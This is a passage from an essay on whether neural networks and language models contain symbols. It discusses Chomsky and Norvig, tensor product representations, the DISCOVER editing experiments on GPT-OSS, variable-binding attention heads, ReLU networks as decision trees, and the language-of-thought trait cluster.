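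Chomsky also argued that statistics could not distinguish "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" from the same words in reverse, because neither had ever occurred. Fernando Pereira tested this in 2001 with a model that sorted words into categories and was trained on newspapers. The model gave the grammatical order a probability 200,000 times higher. Norvig got a ratio of about 10,000 with a cruder model trained only on books from 1800 to 1954, which predate Chomsky's sentence.

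Norvig's best argument is that listening is a problem about probability, whatever form the grammar takes. Even if a speaker knows exactly what to say, the listener receives a noisy, ambiguous signal and has to work out which message was most likely. Norvig adds that grammar itself is less clear-cut than a yes-or-no theory implies. Dictionaries list "quake" as a verb without an object, yet someone has written "It quaked her bowels". Linguists using a strict grammar must either dismiss this as an error or change the rules and risk accepting many bad sentences. With a probabilistic grammar, they can treat the usage as rare.

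Data can also show that an elegant rule is wrong. Norvig checked "I before E except after C" against a trillion words of text. "I before E" alone was right 79% of the time, and adding "except after C" lowered this to 75%, because of words like "science" and "species".

Norvig's argument that a theory of language needs probabilities and data is compatible with Chomsky's argument that good predictions are not enough for an explanation. Both arguments are strong, and a probabilistic grammar with the right structure could satisfy both. Norvig recognised that Chomsky's main complaint was probably about complex models that fit the data without revealing the process that produced it, and he gave a good example of what such a model can lack. A table can list the number of handshakes among up to nine Supreme Court justices, but the formula n(n − 1)/2 also gives the answer if Congress adds a tenth.

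The remaining disagreement is about how much accurate description is worth without such insight. Norvig thought that accurate description makes up most of science. He looked through recent issues of *Science* and *Cell* and judged that every article was more about accurate modelling than insight, though he warned readers that this judgement might be biased. Chomsky thought that science since Galileo had aimed at something other than accurate description.

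## Do neural networks contain symbols?

Chomsky's complaint that some models explain little applies especially well to neural networks, because reading a trained network's weights doesn't show whether it uses anything like symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that a systematic network merely implements a classical system is equally hard to check from the outside. Researchers have therefore started changing the numbers inside networks to see how the output changes.

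### Who chases whom

A neural network represents a word as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The obvious way to represent several words at once is to add their vectors, but this loses the order. If "cats" is (1, 2) and "dogs" is (3, 1), they add up to (4, 3) whichever comes first. The verb adds the same amount in either order, so "cats chase dogs" gets the same code as "dogs chase cats". A network, whether artificial or a brain, needs some way to tie each item to its position. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

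One solution is a separate vector for every combination, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". That takes a huge number of vectors, and learning about one combination doesn't help with the others. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky set out a solution that needs fewer vectors, the tensor product representation. It treats a structure as a set of roles, which are positions such as subject, and fillers, which are the items that occupy them, such as "cats". Each role and each filler has a single vector. The code for a pair is the grid of numbers produced by multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector.

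Suppose the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (1, −1). Writing ⊗ for this kind of multiplication, with a semicolon between the rows of a grid,

cats ⊗ subject = [1, 1; 2, 2]

dogs ⊗ object = [3, −3; 1, −1]

If we leave out the verb, the code for "cats chase dogs" is the sum of the two grids, [4, −2; 3, 1]. The code for "dogs chase cats" is [4, 2; 3, −1], so the two sentences now have different codes.

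We can recover the subject of the first sentence by multiplying each row by the subject vector and adding up the results. The first row gives 4 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = 2 and the second gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4. Dividing both by 2, the product of the subject vector with itself, gives (1, 2), which is "cats". "Dogs" contributes nothing because the product of the subject and object vectors is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. The same steps with the object vector give (3, 1), which is "dogs".

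A similar calculation recovers the fillers exactly as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, and it can still be quite accurate when one is. None of the four numbers in the grid encodes only "cats", so the grid is what van Gelder calls a "functional" code, whose parts can be recovered even though they are not present in it.

### Replacing a network's code with an equation

Smolensky proposed tensor products as a way to design networks. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, a group that includes Smolensky, tested whether ordinary networks arrive at such codes by themselves. Their method, DISCOVER, tries to imitate a network's code E for an input with the equation

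E ≈ W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where fᵢ and rᵢ are the filler and role vectors. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the grid into a vector of the right size. They allow for differences that don't affect the structure, much as a comparison of heights should allow for one person measuring in metres and another in feet.

The method has three steps:

1. Choose a set of roles, and label the items in each input with them.
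2. Adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the equation's output is as close as possible to the network's code.
3. Feed the equation's output into the rest of the network, in place of the real code, and count how often the final answer is completely correct.

McCoy and colleagues first tried this on ten small recurrent networks that had learned to reverse lists of up to six letters without mistakes. The table shows the roles they tried, using the M in "Q M Z C" as an example.

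| Role scheme | Role of M | Number of roles | Result for the reversing networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position from the left | Second | 6 | Poor |
| Position from the right | Third from last | 6 | Nearly as good as two-sided |
| Two-sided position | Both of the above | 21 | At least 99.98% correct in every run |
| Neighbours | Between Q and Z | 729 | Worse than two-sided |
| Bag of words | Present | 1 | Poor |

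The bag-of-words scheme is a control, because it records which letters are in the list but not their positions. If it had worked, the networks' codes would have had no structure to find. The neighbour scheme has far more roles than the others, and therefore far more numbers to adjust, so its worse result suggests that DISCOVER can't fit just anything.

Two-sided positions also worked for three other kinds of network and for two other tasks, copying a list and interleaving its two ends. The average score was above 99% in eleven of the twelve combinations and 97.3% in the other. The networks seem to encode order mainly when the task requires it, since the bag-of-words scheme did fairly well on sorting letters alphabetically, for which the original order is irrelevant.

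### Full stops in seven language models

A language model computes a vector for every token at every layer, so it has no single code for a sentence. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the vector for the full stop would sum up the sentence, because the full stop is the first token whose vector can draw on the whole sentence. They trained a separate network, a decoder, to reconstruct the text from that vector alone. They did this for seven models with public weights: Gemma 3, GPT-2, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1.

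A reconstruction counted as correct only if every word was right. The decoder was always correct for simple sentences like "The spy helped the poet". It usually reconstructed more than 85% of lists of three to five nouns, and more than half of complicated sentences such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer."

The equation matched these results when it was given the right roles. For the simple sentences, subject, verb and object were enough for a perfect score. For lists, two-sided positions did about as well as the models' own vectors. They also did much better than a scheme that used the preceding word as the role, even though that scheme had 301 roles and the two-sided one had 12.

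Two-sided positions also clearly beat grammatical roles on the complicated sentences, even when McCoy and colleagues trained new decoders to produce a diagram of each sentence's grammar. The full stops evidently record word order more than grammatical relations, so the structure inside a network isn't necessarily the one a linguist would expect.

The decoder also worked better on the equation's vectors than on the model's own vectors, which the equation approximates. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it reconstructed 96% of the complicated sentences from the equation's vectors and 71% from the model's.

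### Editing a sentence inside the model

McCoy and colleagues ran a more demanding test on GPT-OSS-20b, a smaller relative of the model that computed MD5. They gave it six tasks from four traditionally symbolic subjects: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three kinds of grammatical change, such as turning a sentence into a question. GPT-OSS-20b got 76% of the syllogisms right and at least 94% on every other task.

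The researchers then replaced the model's vectors with ones computed from the equation, at all 25 layers and for every token that varied between problems, and had the model answer using these replacements. The best scheme assumed that each token's vector encodes that token and all the earlier ones, with task-specific roles such as "adjective describing the object". With this scheme, accuracy was within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's on every task.

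Since a tensor product code is a sum, it should also be possible to change one part of it. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with "the clever doctor helped the lawyer". To move "clever" from the subject to the object, they calculate

new code = old code − (clever ⊗ subject's adjective) + (clever ⊗ object's adjective)

with W applied to each product. The words in the prompt stay the same, but the model should now answer as if they had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

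They report accuracies for moving modifiers in the opposite direction, from object to subject, while the model was putting sentences into the present tense. The edits worked 98% of the time for adjectives, 89% for phrases like "near the actor" and 96% for clauses like "who helped the spy". In arithmetic, they could change the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, which changed the answer from −14 to −34. Such edits worked about 98% of the time. The average accuracy over 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%.

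An edit might only be moving a word along the line, without regard to grammar. To check, McCoy and colleagues compared two sentences:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, "popular" is the fifth word, and moving it to "librarian" makes it the eighth. But in the first it moves from a phrase about the subject to the object, and in the second from the object to a phrase about the object. If only word order mattered, the edit for one sentence would work on the other. In such tests, the right edit worked at least 94% of the time, and the edit meant for the other sentence at most 7%. The contrast was weaker for clauses with "who", where the wrong edit sometimes worked in more than half of cases, so word order probably plays some part.

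### Pairs the equation has never met

None of this rules out the wasteful solution to the binding problem, which is to use a separate vector for every combination. With enough parameters, the equation could store each combination's vector separately.

McCoy and colleagues therefore refitted the equation without certain word-position pairs. For example, they might fit it to sentences with "doctor" in every position except subject, then use it to predict the network's code for a sentence with "doctor" as the subject. If a network's codes for different pairs are unrelated, the equation can at best be used to identify the missing words and assign them to the empty positions at random. With n missing words, the chance of placing them all correctly is 1/n!, or 1/6 for three words.

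The equation did much better than this for all seven language models and for five of the six tasks in GPT-OSS. It did not do much better on the sixth task, arithmetic, or in one of the twelve combinations of small network and task. McCoy and colleagues also built two artificial encoders whose workings they knew, one using tensor products and the other using an unrelated random vector for each pair. DISCOVER imitated both almost perfectly on familiar pairs, but on new pairs it succeeded only with the tensor-product encoder. A good fit on familiar pairs is therefore weak evidence of binding, and most of the evidence comes from the tests with new pairs.

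These tests needed a penalty on using more dimensions in the equation than necessary. In three language models, accuracy with five unseen pairs was zero without the penalty and between 86% and 90% with it. The penalty is a reasonable precaution against memorization, and McCoy and colleagues set its strength using different pairs from those in the final test. But the need for a penalty also means that a method that could fit the data in other ways did not readily recover the structure.

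### Variables in attention heads

DISCOVER describes a network's codes but not the steps that produce or use them. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the steps. They gave Llama 3 70B puzzles such as

lamp fox lamp, cup rain cup, tree sky …

where the answer is "tree". The pattern is ABA. In the other kind of puzzle it is ABB, and the answer would be "sky". The words were random, so knowing which words usually go together is no help. Gary Marcus and others had used similar patterns in 1999 to argue that seven-month-old babies can learn abstract rules. The model got 95% right.

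Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that do this. In the early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare each word with the others in its group and mark it as an A or a B. In the middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use the pattern of As and Bs to predict which letter comes next. In the later layers, "retrieval heads" look up the word that the predicted letter stands for in the current group. This last step resembles how an ordinary program replaces a variable with its value.

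The evidence comes from copying numbers from one run of the model into another. In "lamp fox lamp" the last "lamp" is an A, and in "fox lamp lamp" it is a B. Suppose researchers copy a head's output at the last "lamp" from the second run into the first. If the head encodes only the word, the model's answer should not change, because the word is the same in both runs. If it encodes the variable, the model should shift towards the ABB answer, and for a small number of heads it did. Disabling these heads quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, whereas disabling other heads in the same layers had a comparable effect only when almost all of them were disabled.

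The variables were not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two groups of heads still carried some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest this may help explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others, even when the logic is the same.

In slides presenting the work, Yang and colleagues report similar mechanisms in three of four model families, with GPT-2 as the exception. They also found the three stages in analogy problems, but different tasks may use different heads. If so, the model has several special-purpose mechanisms, unlike MYCIN, which had one interpreter for all its rules. Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* found that the three stages were working before the models could solve the puzzles reliably. Copying activity from runs with more examples into runs with a single example raised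 accuracy from 17% to 88%.

### Varied data makes the difference

A transformer is designed to compare positions and look things up, so its architecture might be what makes variables possible. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested this by training small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB puzzles. They replaced a network's average code for "A" with its average code for "B" and measured how often it switched to the other rule's answer.

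The swap never worked with a vocabulary of 50 words, worked 5% of the time with 100, and nearly always worked with 500 or more. Using ten rules instead of two raised the success rate for 100 words from 5% to 95%. Li and Webb also trained networks on data where some words appeared only as A and others only as B. The more such words there were, the less often the swap worked, and it almost never worked when every word had a fixed role. These networks still solved nearly all ordinary test puzzles, but with a small vocabulary they failed when the words exchanged roles.

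The architecture mattered much less. Removing the transformer features that seem most useful for handling variables had little effect, and a plain network without attention reached 100% in all five runs. Li and Webb's standard transformers had the same design as the smallest GPT-2, so the design probably does not explain why GPT-2 was an exception.

The result for the plain network could also mean that the swap is too easy a test. Any network that solves the puzzle for arbitrary words must record which of two rules applies, and the swap may detect only that record, not a system of symbols that combine. Li and Webb also found only the first of the three groups of heads in their transformers, which applied the rule differently from Llama.

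Even so, the experiments show that two networks with the same design and nearly the same score can differ in whether they have a variable of this kind. Neither the label "statistical", which applies to both, nor an ordinary test of their behaviour reveals which one has it.

### How much of the structure did the researchers supply?

Someone has to choose the roles before DISCOVER can begin. For the grammatical tasks, McCoy and colleagues wrote a parser that labels each word as the subject's noun, the object's adjective and so on. One could therefore suspect that the symbols came from the parser rather than the network.

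The schemes that failed are good evidence that DISCOVER does not simply impose whatever structure it is given. If it did, the 729 neighbour roles should have worked at least as well as the 21 two-sided ones, but they did worse. In the syllogisms, the task-specific scheme did better than two-sided positions despite having fewer roles (1,772 against 1,956). Soulos and others also developed a version of DISCOVER in 2020 that finds roles by itself.

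But a scheme can fit well because it is richer than the network's own. Two-sided positions would perfectly fit a network that only counted from the left, because the equation doesn't have to use the position counted from the right. A good fit therefore shows that a network's encoding has some structure of roles and fillers, but not which roles it uses. It also doesn't explain how GPT-OSS identifies the subject, since the parser supplied that information for the equation.

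### Is the structure in use?

Researchers can often decode information from a network that the network itself never uses. McCoy and colleagues recognise that this objection applies to the experiments on full stops, because a separately trained decoder extracted the information. The experiments show that the information is present in an orderly form, but the language model might not use it.

The edits to GPT-OSS changed its later processing in the predicted way, which answers the objection for that model. The copying experiments answer it for variables in Llama. McCoy and colleagues did not run similar edits on the answers of the other six language models, so there is much less evidence that those models use the structure in their full stops.

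### The same word in two roles

Another objection is to tensor products themselves. On paper, "cats" is the same token whether it is the subject or the object, but in a tensor product its code depends on its role. In the example above, "cats" is [1, 1; 2, 2] as the subject and [1, −1; 2, −2] as the object. A standard way to measure the overlap between two codes is to multiply the matching numbers and add up the results:

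1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) + 2 × 2 + 2 × (−2) = 0

The two codes for "cats" have an overlap of 0, while the codes for "cats" and "dogs" as subjects have an overlap of 10. A process that relied on overlap would not detect that the two sentences are about the same animals. The filler seems to have lost the independence that makes a symbol reusable.

The independence lies in how the codes are made. The same (1, 2) goes into both grids, and the same kind of calculation recovers it. The results for new pairs suggest that this is true of trained networks too. The equation could predict the code for "doctor" as a subject from separately learned values for "doctor" and for subjects, which would be impossible if the network's codes for the two roles were unrelated.

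However, those pairs were new only to the equation, and the networks had probably been trained on them. Networks often do worse on pairs that were not in their training data. In 2020 Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, one of McCoy's co-authors, trained networks on sentences where words like "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject, and the networks often made mistakes when "hedgehog" was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop a compositional code only for the combinations it has encountered. This would explain how a network can have such a code and still fail at "jump twice". Networks that fail in this way differ from a Prolog program, where a name that has only appeared in the first position works immediately in the second.

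### Implemented, eliminated or approximated

There are three main views of how symbols and neural networks are related. On the implementational view, which Fodor and Pylyshyn held and Marcus defended in 1998, a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one. On the eliminative view, which McCoy and colleagues trace to Rumelhart, Hinton and McClelland, the success of networks allows us to drop symbols from theories of the mind. McClelland and others wrote in 2010 that symbolic theories are "occasionally useful but often misleading". Smolensky proposed a third view in 1988, now called limitivism. It holds that networks only approximate symbol systems in practice, but would become exact ones in some limit, such as endless training or zero noise.

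McCoy and colleagues favour limitivism, and Yang and colleagues in effect do too. Yang and colleagues describe the mechanism as approximate, and they think their results show that reasoning needs symbols, as others had long claimed, but that the symbols don't have to be built in. Griffiths and colleagues, who include McCoy and Webb, also expected the truth to be somewhere between the two extremes. They added that settling the question will require a clearer philosophical account of when one system counts as implementing another. A transformer can, in principle, implement a symbol system exactly. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2025) describes a symbolic programming language that can express any computation and compiles into a kind of transformer, but this doesn't show that training would produce such a network.

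The experiments count most against the eliminative view, at least for the models and tasks they cover. The fillers in GPT-OSS stand for words, combine with roles and can be reused in different positions, so they meet most of the requirements for being symbols, although they are only approximately discrete. It would be hard to explain why adding and subtracting the right products moves an adjective in GPT-OSS without referring to these fillers.

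The case for limitivism over the implementational view is weaker. McCoy and colleagues point out that edits worked 90% of the time, whereas in a true symbol system they would work 100% of the time. But edits would also sometimes fail if the network used a precise set of roles that differed slightly from the researchers' set. McCoy and colleagues also note that the decoder did better with the equation's vectors (96%) than with the model's own (71%), and they conclude that the equation is a clean version of a structure that the model realises imperfectly. That is plausible, but the equation also had an advantage because it started from the correct words and positions, so its vector would include any word that the model's vector had lost.

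Eliminativists can still fairly reply that the tasks were unusually favourable to symbols. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that a simple symbolic program could do all of them perfectly. No such program can translate a novel or hold a conversation as well as a language model can, and many connectionists think symbols fail to capture the graded, irregular side of language. Nobody has yet fitted tensor products to a model while it translates or converses.

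## Does the distinction depend on the level of description or on a cluster of traits?

One can describe GPT-OSS in terms of subjects and adjectives, long lists of numbers, or ones and zeros in memory chips, and all of these descriptions can be true at once. "Symbolic" and "statistical" may therefore apply to descriptions of a system rather than to the system itself. Another way to keep the words without a sharp criterion is to treat "symbolic" as a cluster of traits that usually occur together, so that a system can lack some of them and still qualify.

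### Marr's three levels

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information, such as one that adds 27 and 15. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and what a correct solution is, in this case the sum, 42. The name "computational" is confusing because this level leaves out how the system computes. The algorithmic level concerns how the system represents the numbers and what steps it takes. A schoolchild adds the ones, carries a 1 and adds the tens, while a computer does something similar with binary digits. The implementation level concerns what physically carries out the steps, such as a hand with a pencil or a set of transistors.

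In *Looking back, looking ahead* (2021), Goel recalls a 1988 article, written with Balakrishnan Chandrasekaran and Dean Allemang, that used these levels to try to settle the dispute about AI. The three argued that symbolic and connectionist AI offered different representations and mechanisms for carrying out a solution, but that the hard part was at the computational level, where someone has to work out how knowledge divides a complex task into manageable ones. Goel reports that many connectionists reject Marr's framework because they think the hardware affects which algorithms are practical, so one can't study the levels separately. For example, comparing an image with a million stored patterns at once suits a brain, but not a machine that takes one step at a time. Goel considers their argument valid.

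Griffiths and colleagues place symbols at the computational level of description, because grammar, logic and programming languages define many of the problems that people and language models have to solve. They think neural networks provide an increasingly complete account, at the algorithmic level, of how minds and brains approximate the solutions.

Separating levels of description helps avoid the common mistake of inferring how a system works from a theory of what it should conclude. Suppose someone knows that a ball is under one of two cups, sees that the left cup is empty and picks the cup on the right. Logic explains why this choice is correct, but it doesn't show that the person applied a stored rule about the word "or". Similarly, Bayes' theorem can specify the best conclusion from some evidence, or it can be a calculation that a system performs, as the trained spam filter does.

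### Learning from a few examples

Griffiths and colleagues discuss three traditional signs of symbols, which are compositionality, productivity and learning from very little data. The third depends on a learner's inductive biases, the factors that lead it to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. In their example, a learner hears that "1,2 → 3" is valid and has to guess what else is. One learner might guess "3,4 → 5" because the numbers count upwards, while another might guess "3,4 → 3" because it ends in the same character as the example.

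People seem to have biases that help them learn a lot from little data. They learn a language from roughly 10 million to 100 million words, whereas large language models train on trillions, and models trained on a human-sized amount are much less impressive. Until recently, only models with built-in symbols, such as the program that inferred "powers of two" from four numbers, could match people's biases.

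Meta-learning, or training on many small learning problems, has changed this. A network trained on sets of images in which shape always determines the category tends to categorise by shape in new problems too. Relabelling the same images by colour gives it a colour bias instead. One version of meta-learning looks for starting weights that need only a few small adjustments to solve any problem of the kind used in training, so these weights act like a prior in Bayes' theorem. In 2025, McCoy and Griffiths used meta-learning to produce a network that learned formal languages from few examples.

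Such a network learns quickly only after a great deal of practice, so it doesn't refute the claim that networks need a lot of data. But people don't start from nothing either, since babies seem inclined to track objects and infer causes. The result does show that practice problems from symbolic systems can give a network a bias towards symbolic solutions without any built-in symbols.

Griffiths and colleagues conclude that all three signs have lost most of their value as evidence about procedures, because networks now show them too. They don't claim to have shown that human thought lacks symbols. They acknowledge that networks trained on about as much data as a child gets, including video recorded from a child's point of view, do not yet have strong symbolic abilities. They recommend also comparing error patterns, reaction times and what people can put into words to find out what procedure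 people use.

### Symbolic problems and symbolic procedures

As a theory of the mind, this proposal is sensible, and it also explains how a network can be so good at symbolic tasks. It is less useful for sorting AI systems, because the problem and the procedure can vary independently:

| | Applies rules to tokens | Calculates with learned numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Does this statement follow from these rules? | Prolog interpreter | Language model |
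| Is this message probably spam? | Outlook's patterns | Trained spam filter |

The rows classify tasks, so a language model shares a row with Prolog, and Outlook's patterns share a row with the trained filter. Only the columns, which describe procedures, separate the two traditions. But using the columns requires knowing what makes a procedure symbolic, which brings back all the earlier difficulties with tokens and explicit rules.

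The levels also do not divide neatly into symbols for the problem and networks for the procedure. McCoy and colleagues moved an adjective inside GPT-OSS by adding and subtracting roles and fillers, which changed the model's procedure rather than redescribing its task. Griffiths and colleagues had already allowed for this, writing that support for symbols at the algorithmic level might come from a better understanding of how networks implement them.

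Goel gives the example of a connectionist and a symbolicist who disagree about the same image-recognition network. The connectionist may say that the network contains no prior knowledge. The symbolicist may reply that its designers built in the knowledge that a cat is still a cat when it moves to another part of the picture, because they made the network respond to an object in the same way wherever it appears. Both describe the network correctly, but they disagree about whether a fact built into its structure counts as knowledge.

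### What a network that writes Python can prove

The computer scientist Csaba Veres used programming languages to argue that a network's success reveals little about whether the thing it models is symbolic. Python has an exact grammar, and its designers decided which strings are valid programs. Veres (2021), in *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language*, presents the argument as a proof by contradiction:

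1. Suppose that networks' success with English shows that English doesn't depend on grammatical rules.
2. Networks also succeed at writing Python.
3. By the same reasoning, Python doesn't depend on grammatical rules.
4. But it does, so the reasoning is wrong.

*A Précis of Language Models are not Models of Language* (Veres, 2022) considers two explanations of how a network writes valid Python. If the network has learned the grammar, it implements a symbolic system, and the main question is how it learned the rules without instruction. If it has picked up statistical patterns instead, it can imitate a rule-governed system without knowing the rules, and it might be doing the same with English. Under both explanations, the network's success at writing Python is not evidence against grammar.

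Veres also thought that the models of the time had little or no grasp of what programs mean, and the evidence for this was fairly good. On one set of introductory problems, only about 3% of a model's solutions failed because of syntax errors, but the best model passed every test on just 3.9% of the problems. In another experiment, a model with 137 billion weights had to predict a program's output in two test cases. It got both right 8.6% of the time when given the program and 10.2% when given only examples of inputs and outputs. The performance of OpenAI's Codex also fell exponentially as researchers increased the number of simple steps chained together, such as "remove all vowels from the string".

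This part of the case is out of date. GPT-OSS-20b, a fairly small model, predicted the output of short Python programs well. The language models that translated a Breakout-playing network into Python had to get the meaning right as well as the syntax. By late 2026, the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

The proof by contradiction still holds, because it relies on networks succeeding, but it proves less about English than Veres suggests. Python's grammar is written down in a reference manual and built into the software that runs Python programs, so nothing about a network could change it. English has no such manual, so if it has an exact grammar, that grammar is a fact about its speakers. As with compositionality, a network that matched speakers without using rules would weaken the case for such a grammar, though people might still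 use rules. Veres also leaves out the possibility that a network approximates a grammar, which is what the experiments on GPT-OSS suggest.

### Rewriting a network as a decision tree

Many neural networks use a simple kind of unit called a ReLU. It outputs its total input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, which mathematicians write as max(0, z). Two such units are enough for "one or the other but not both", which a network without hidden units can't compute:

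f(x, y) = max(0, x + y) − 2 × max(0, x + y − 1)

If x and y are 0 or 1, the output is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Each unit is either on or off, and once we know which units are on, the rest is ordinary addition and multiplication. We can therefore replace the network with rules:

- If x + y is 0 or less, the output is 0.
- If x + y is more than 0 but no more than 1, the output is x + y.
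- If x + y is more than 1, the output is 2 − x − y.

These rules form a decision tree that gives the same answer as the network for every pair of numbers. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) extends this equivalence to large classes of networks and notes that, for small networks, the tree can be faster to compute. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network, one in which signals never loop back, has an equivalent tree. The proof doesn't cover transformers, because their attention heads use a smoother function than ReLU. *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method for deriving such trees with symbols in their conditions.

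The translation also works in the other direction. *Programming by Rewards* (2020) shows how to encode any tree of yes-or-no questions as a three-layer network. The first layer has one unit for each question, so it has 2ʰ − 1 units for a complete tree with h questions on each path. One could turn ID3's weather tree into such a network by first splitting its three-way question about the outlook into yes-or-no questions.

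If a translation were enough to make a system symbolic, every ReLU network would be symbolic and, by the same reasoning, every decision tree would be a neural network. But the trees translated from networks are usually nothing like the ones people write. Each test can involve a weighted sum of every input, so a tree for recognising digits might test whether a particular sum over 784 pixels is positive. We have no reason to expect these sums to stand for anything. The tree can also be enormous. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that M units can represent a tree with 2ᴹ endpoints, which is over a million for 20 units and about 10⁹⁰ for 300.

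Even when the network and its equivalent tree both fit in a computer, they are different procedures. Suppose 20 units can be on or off in any combination, and someone changes the weight on one unit's output. This changes a single number in the network, but the tree needs a new formula at every endpoint where the unit is on, which is more than half a million of them. Training on one example would change the network's answers to many other inputs, whereas in a tree with separate formulas it could change one endpoint and leave the rest alone. The two would therefore probably stop giving the same answers after further training.

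The philosopher Aronowitz argues similarly that mental representations differ in how they are learned, change and decay, and that matching behaviour can be "a temporary and shallow equivalence". Aronowitz was commenting on *The best game in town* (Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, 2023), which identifies mental symbols by a cluster of traits.

### Six traits of a language of thought

The language-of-thought hypothesis, which Jerry Fodor put forward in 1975, holds that thinking uses sentence-like mental symbols with their own syntax. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues list six traits of such a language:

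1. **Discrete constituents.** One can delete "square" from "that is a pink square object" and leave the other words intact. In a picture of a pink square, the same patch of paint shows both the colour and the shape.
2. **Role-filler independence.** "John" is the same symbol in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", and so is the role of the one who loves.
3. **Predicate–argument structure.** A predicate applies to something to make a claim that is true or false, as in "John smokes".
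4. **Logical operators.** There are symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if".
5. **Inferential promiscuity.** The mind can use the representations automatically in many kinds of inference, without putting them into English or any other natural language.
6. **Abstract content.** A symbol can stand for bottles in general, without specifying a shape or colour.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues leave systematicity and productivity off their list. They think both are good evidence for a language of thought, but they allow for one that isn't fully systematic or has no recursion. The six traits they do list aren't strict requirements either. "Many, perhaps all, of these properties are not necessary", they write, and other kinds of representation may have some of them too.

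Quilty-Dunn and colleagues instead suggest that the traits form what the philosopher Richard Boyd called a homeostatic property cluster, in which having some of the traits makes the others more likely. Biological species are the standard example. Tigers usually have stripes, four legs and sharp teeth, but a tiger born without stripes is still a tiger. These traits go together because tigers share genes and breed with one another. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues think that evolution may similarly have favoured the six traits as a group, because each makes general-purpose reasoning more powerful.

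Their evidence includes "object files", the temporary records that the visual system uses to track objects. People can forget an object's colour but remember its orientation or, if it was a book, whether it was open. They also sometimes attach a remembered feature to the wrong object. This suggests that object files, unlike pictures, store features as separate, reusable parts. There is evidence that they also have predicates and abstract content, but nobody seems to have tested them for logical operators.

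AI systems vary in how many of the cluster's traits they have. The Prolog rules for ancestors have nearly all of them. Outlook's patterns have discrete constituents and the operator "and", but no roles or predicates. A language model can write sentences with the first four traits and draw conclusions from them on almost any subject, so judging by its text, it is much more symbolic than Outlook's patterns. Whether it has the traits internally depends partly on whether tensor products count. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues exclude them because a filler's code changes with its role.

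It is also doubtful that anything in AI causes the traits to occur together. Programs don't inherit traits through breeding, as members of a species do, and a designer can add one trait without the others. The nearest thing to a common cause may be formal logic, from which designers borrowed tokens, operators and predicates as a set. That would explain why Prolog has many of the traits and a chess program that stores the board as 64 numbers has few.

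### Is the cluster too easy to find?

Commenting on Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, Nuhu Osman Attah and Edouard Machery objected that some of the traits are so vague that researchers can find them almost anywhere. They thought it unfair to count swapped colours as evidence of role-filler independence while rejecting networks that combine roles and fillers, because nobody had explained what makes two representations the same.

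They also argued that the traits are weak evidence if other kinds of representation can produce them. Suppose a set of traits has a 90% chance of appearing in a system with a language of thought and a 60% chance in one without. By Bayes' theorem, finding the traits then multiplies the odds of a language of thought by only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Attah and Machery pointed out that neural networks such as the language model BERT have several of the traits together, and that even object files, the best case in the article, showed only four of the six.

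The authors replied that the evidence on object files could have turned out differently. Features could have faded from memory together, as they might if object files were more like pictures. They invited critics to specify another kind of representation and show that it explains the results better. This answers the charge that the traits are empty well, but it doesn't rule out networks, which can also store features separately.

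Sam Whitman McGrath and colleagues asked whether the six traits are only signs of a language of thought or are what having one consists of. If they are only signs, something else must cause them, and a network could have all six without having a language of thought. If having a language of thought just means having the traits, a network with enough of them has one. McGrath and colleagues added that some clustering is inevitable because predicate–argument structure already requires the first two traits, so the evidence has to show more clustering than that.

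The authors admitted that on this question "in the end we just don't know what we think." They provisionally assumed that the traits are signs of something deeper, perhaps a mechanism nobody has identified yet. That may be reasonable for a research programme, since biologists could classify species long before they knew about genes. But it means we can't yet use the cluster to decide whether a language model with most of the traits is symbolic.

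### Does it describe people?

Other critics thought the traits fit human thought poorly. In *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, Lupyan (2023) notes that children can count the words in a spoken sentence only if they can read. If thought consisted of discrete parts that matched words, children should not need schooling to count words. Children under about five also have great difficulty learning categories defined by simple logical rules, and adults struggle with "one or the other but not both". Lupyan thinks reasoning by rules should be much easier if logical operators underlie everyday thinking.

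The developmental psychologist Susan Carey doubted that logical operators exist in thought before language. When 15-month-olds look for a toy hidden in one of two cups and learn that one cup is empty, they still choose the empty cup half the time. At 17 months they succeed, and by about that age children understand "no" and "not".

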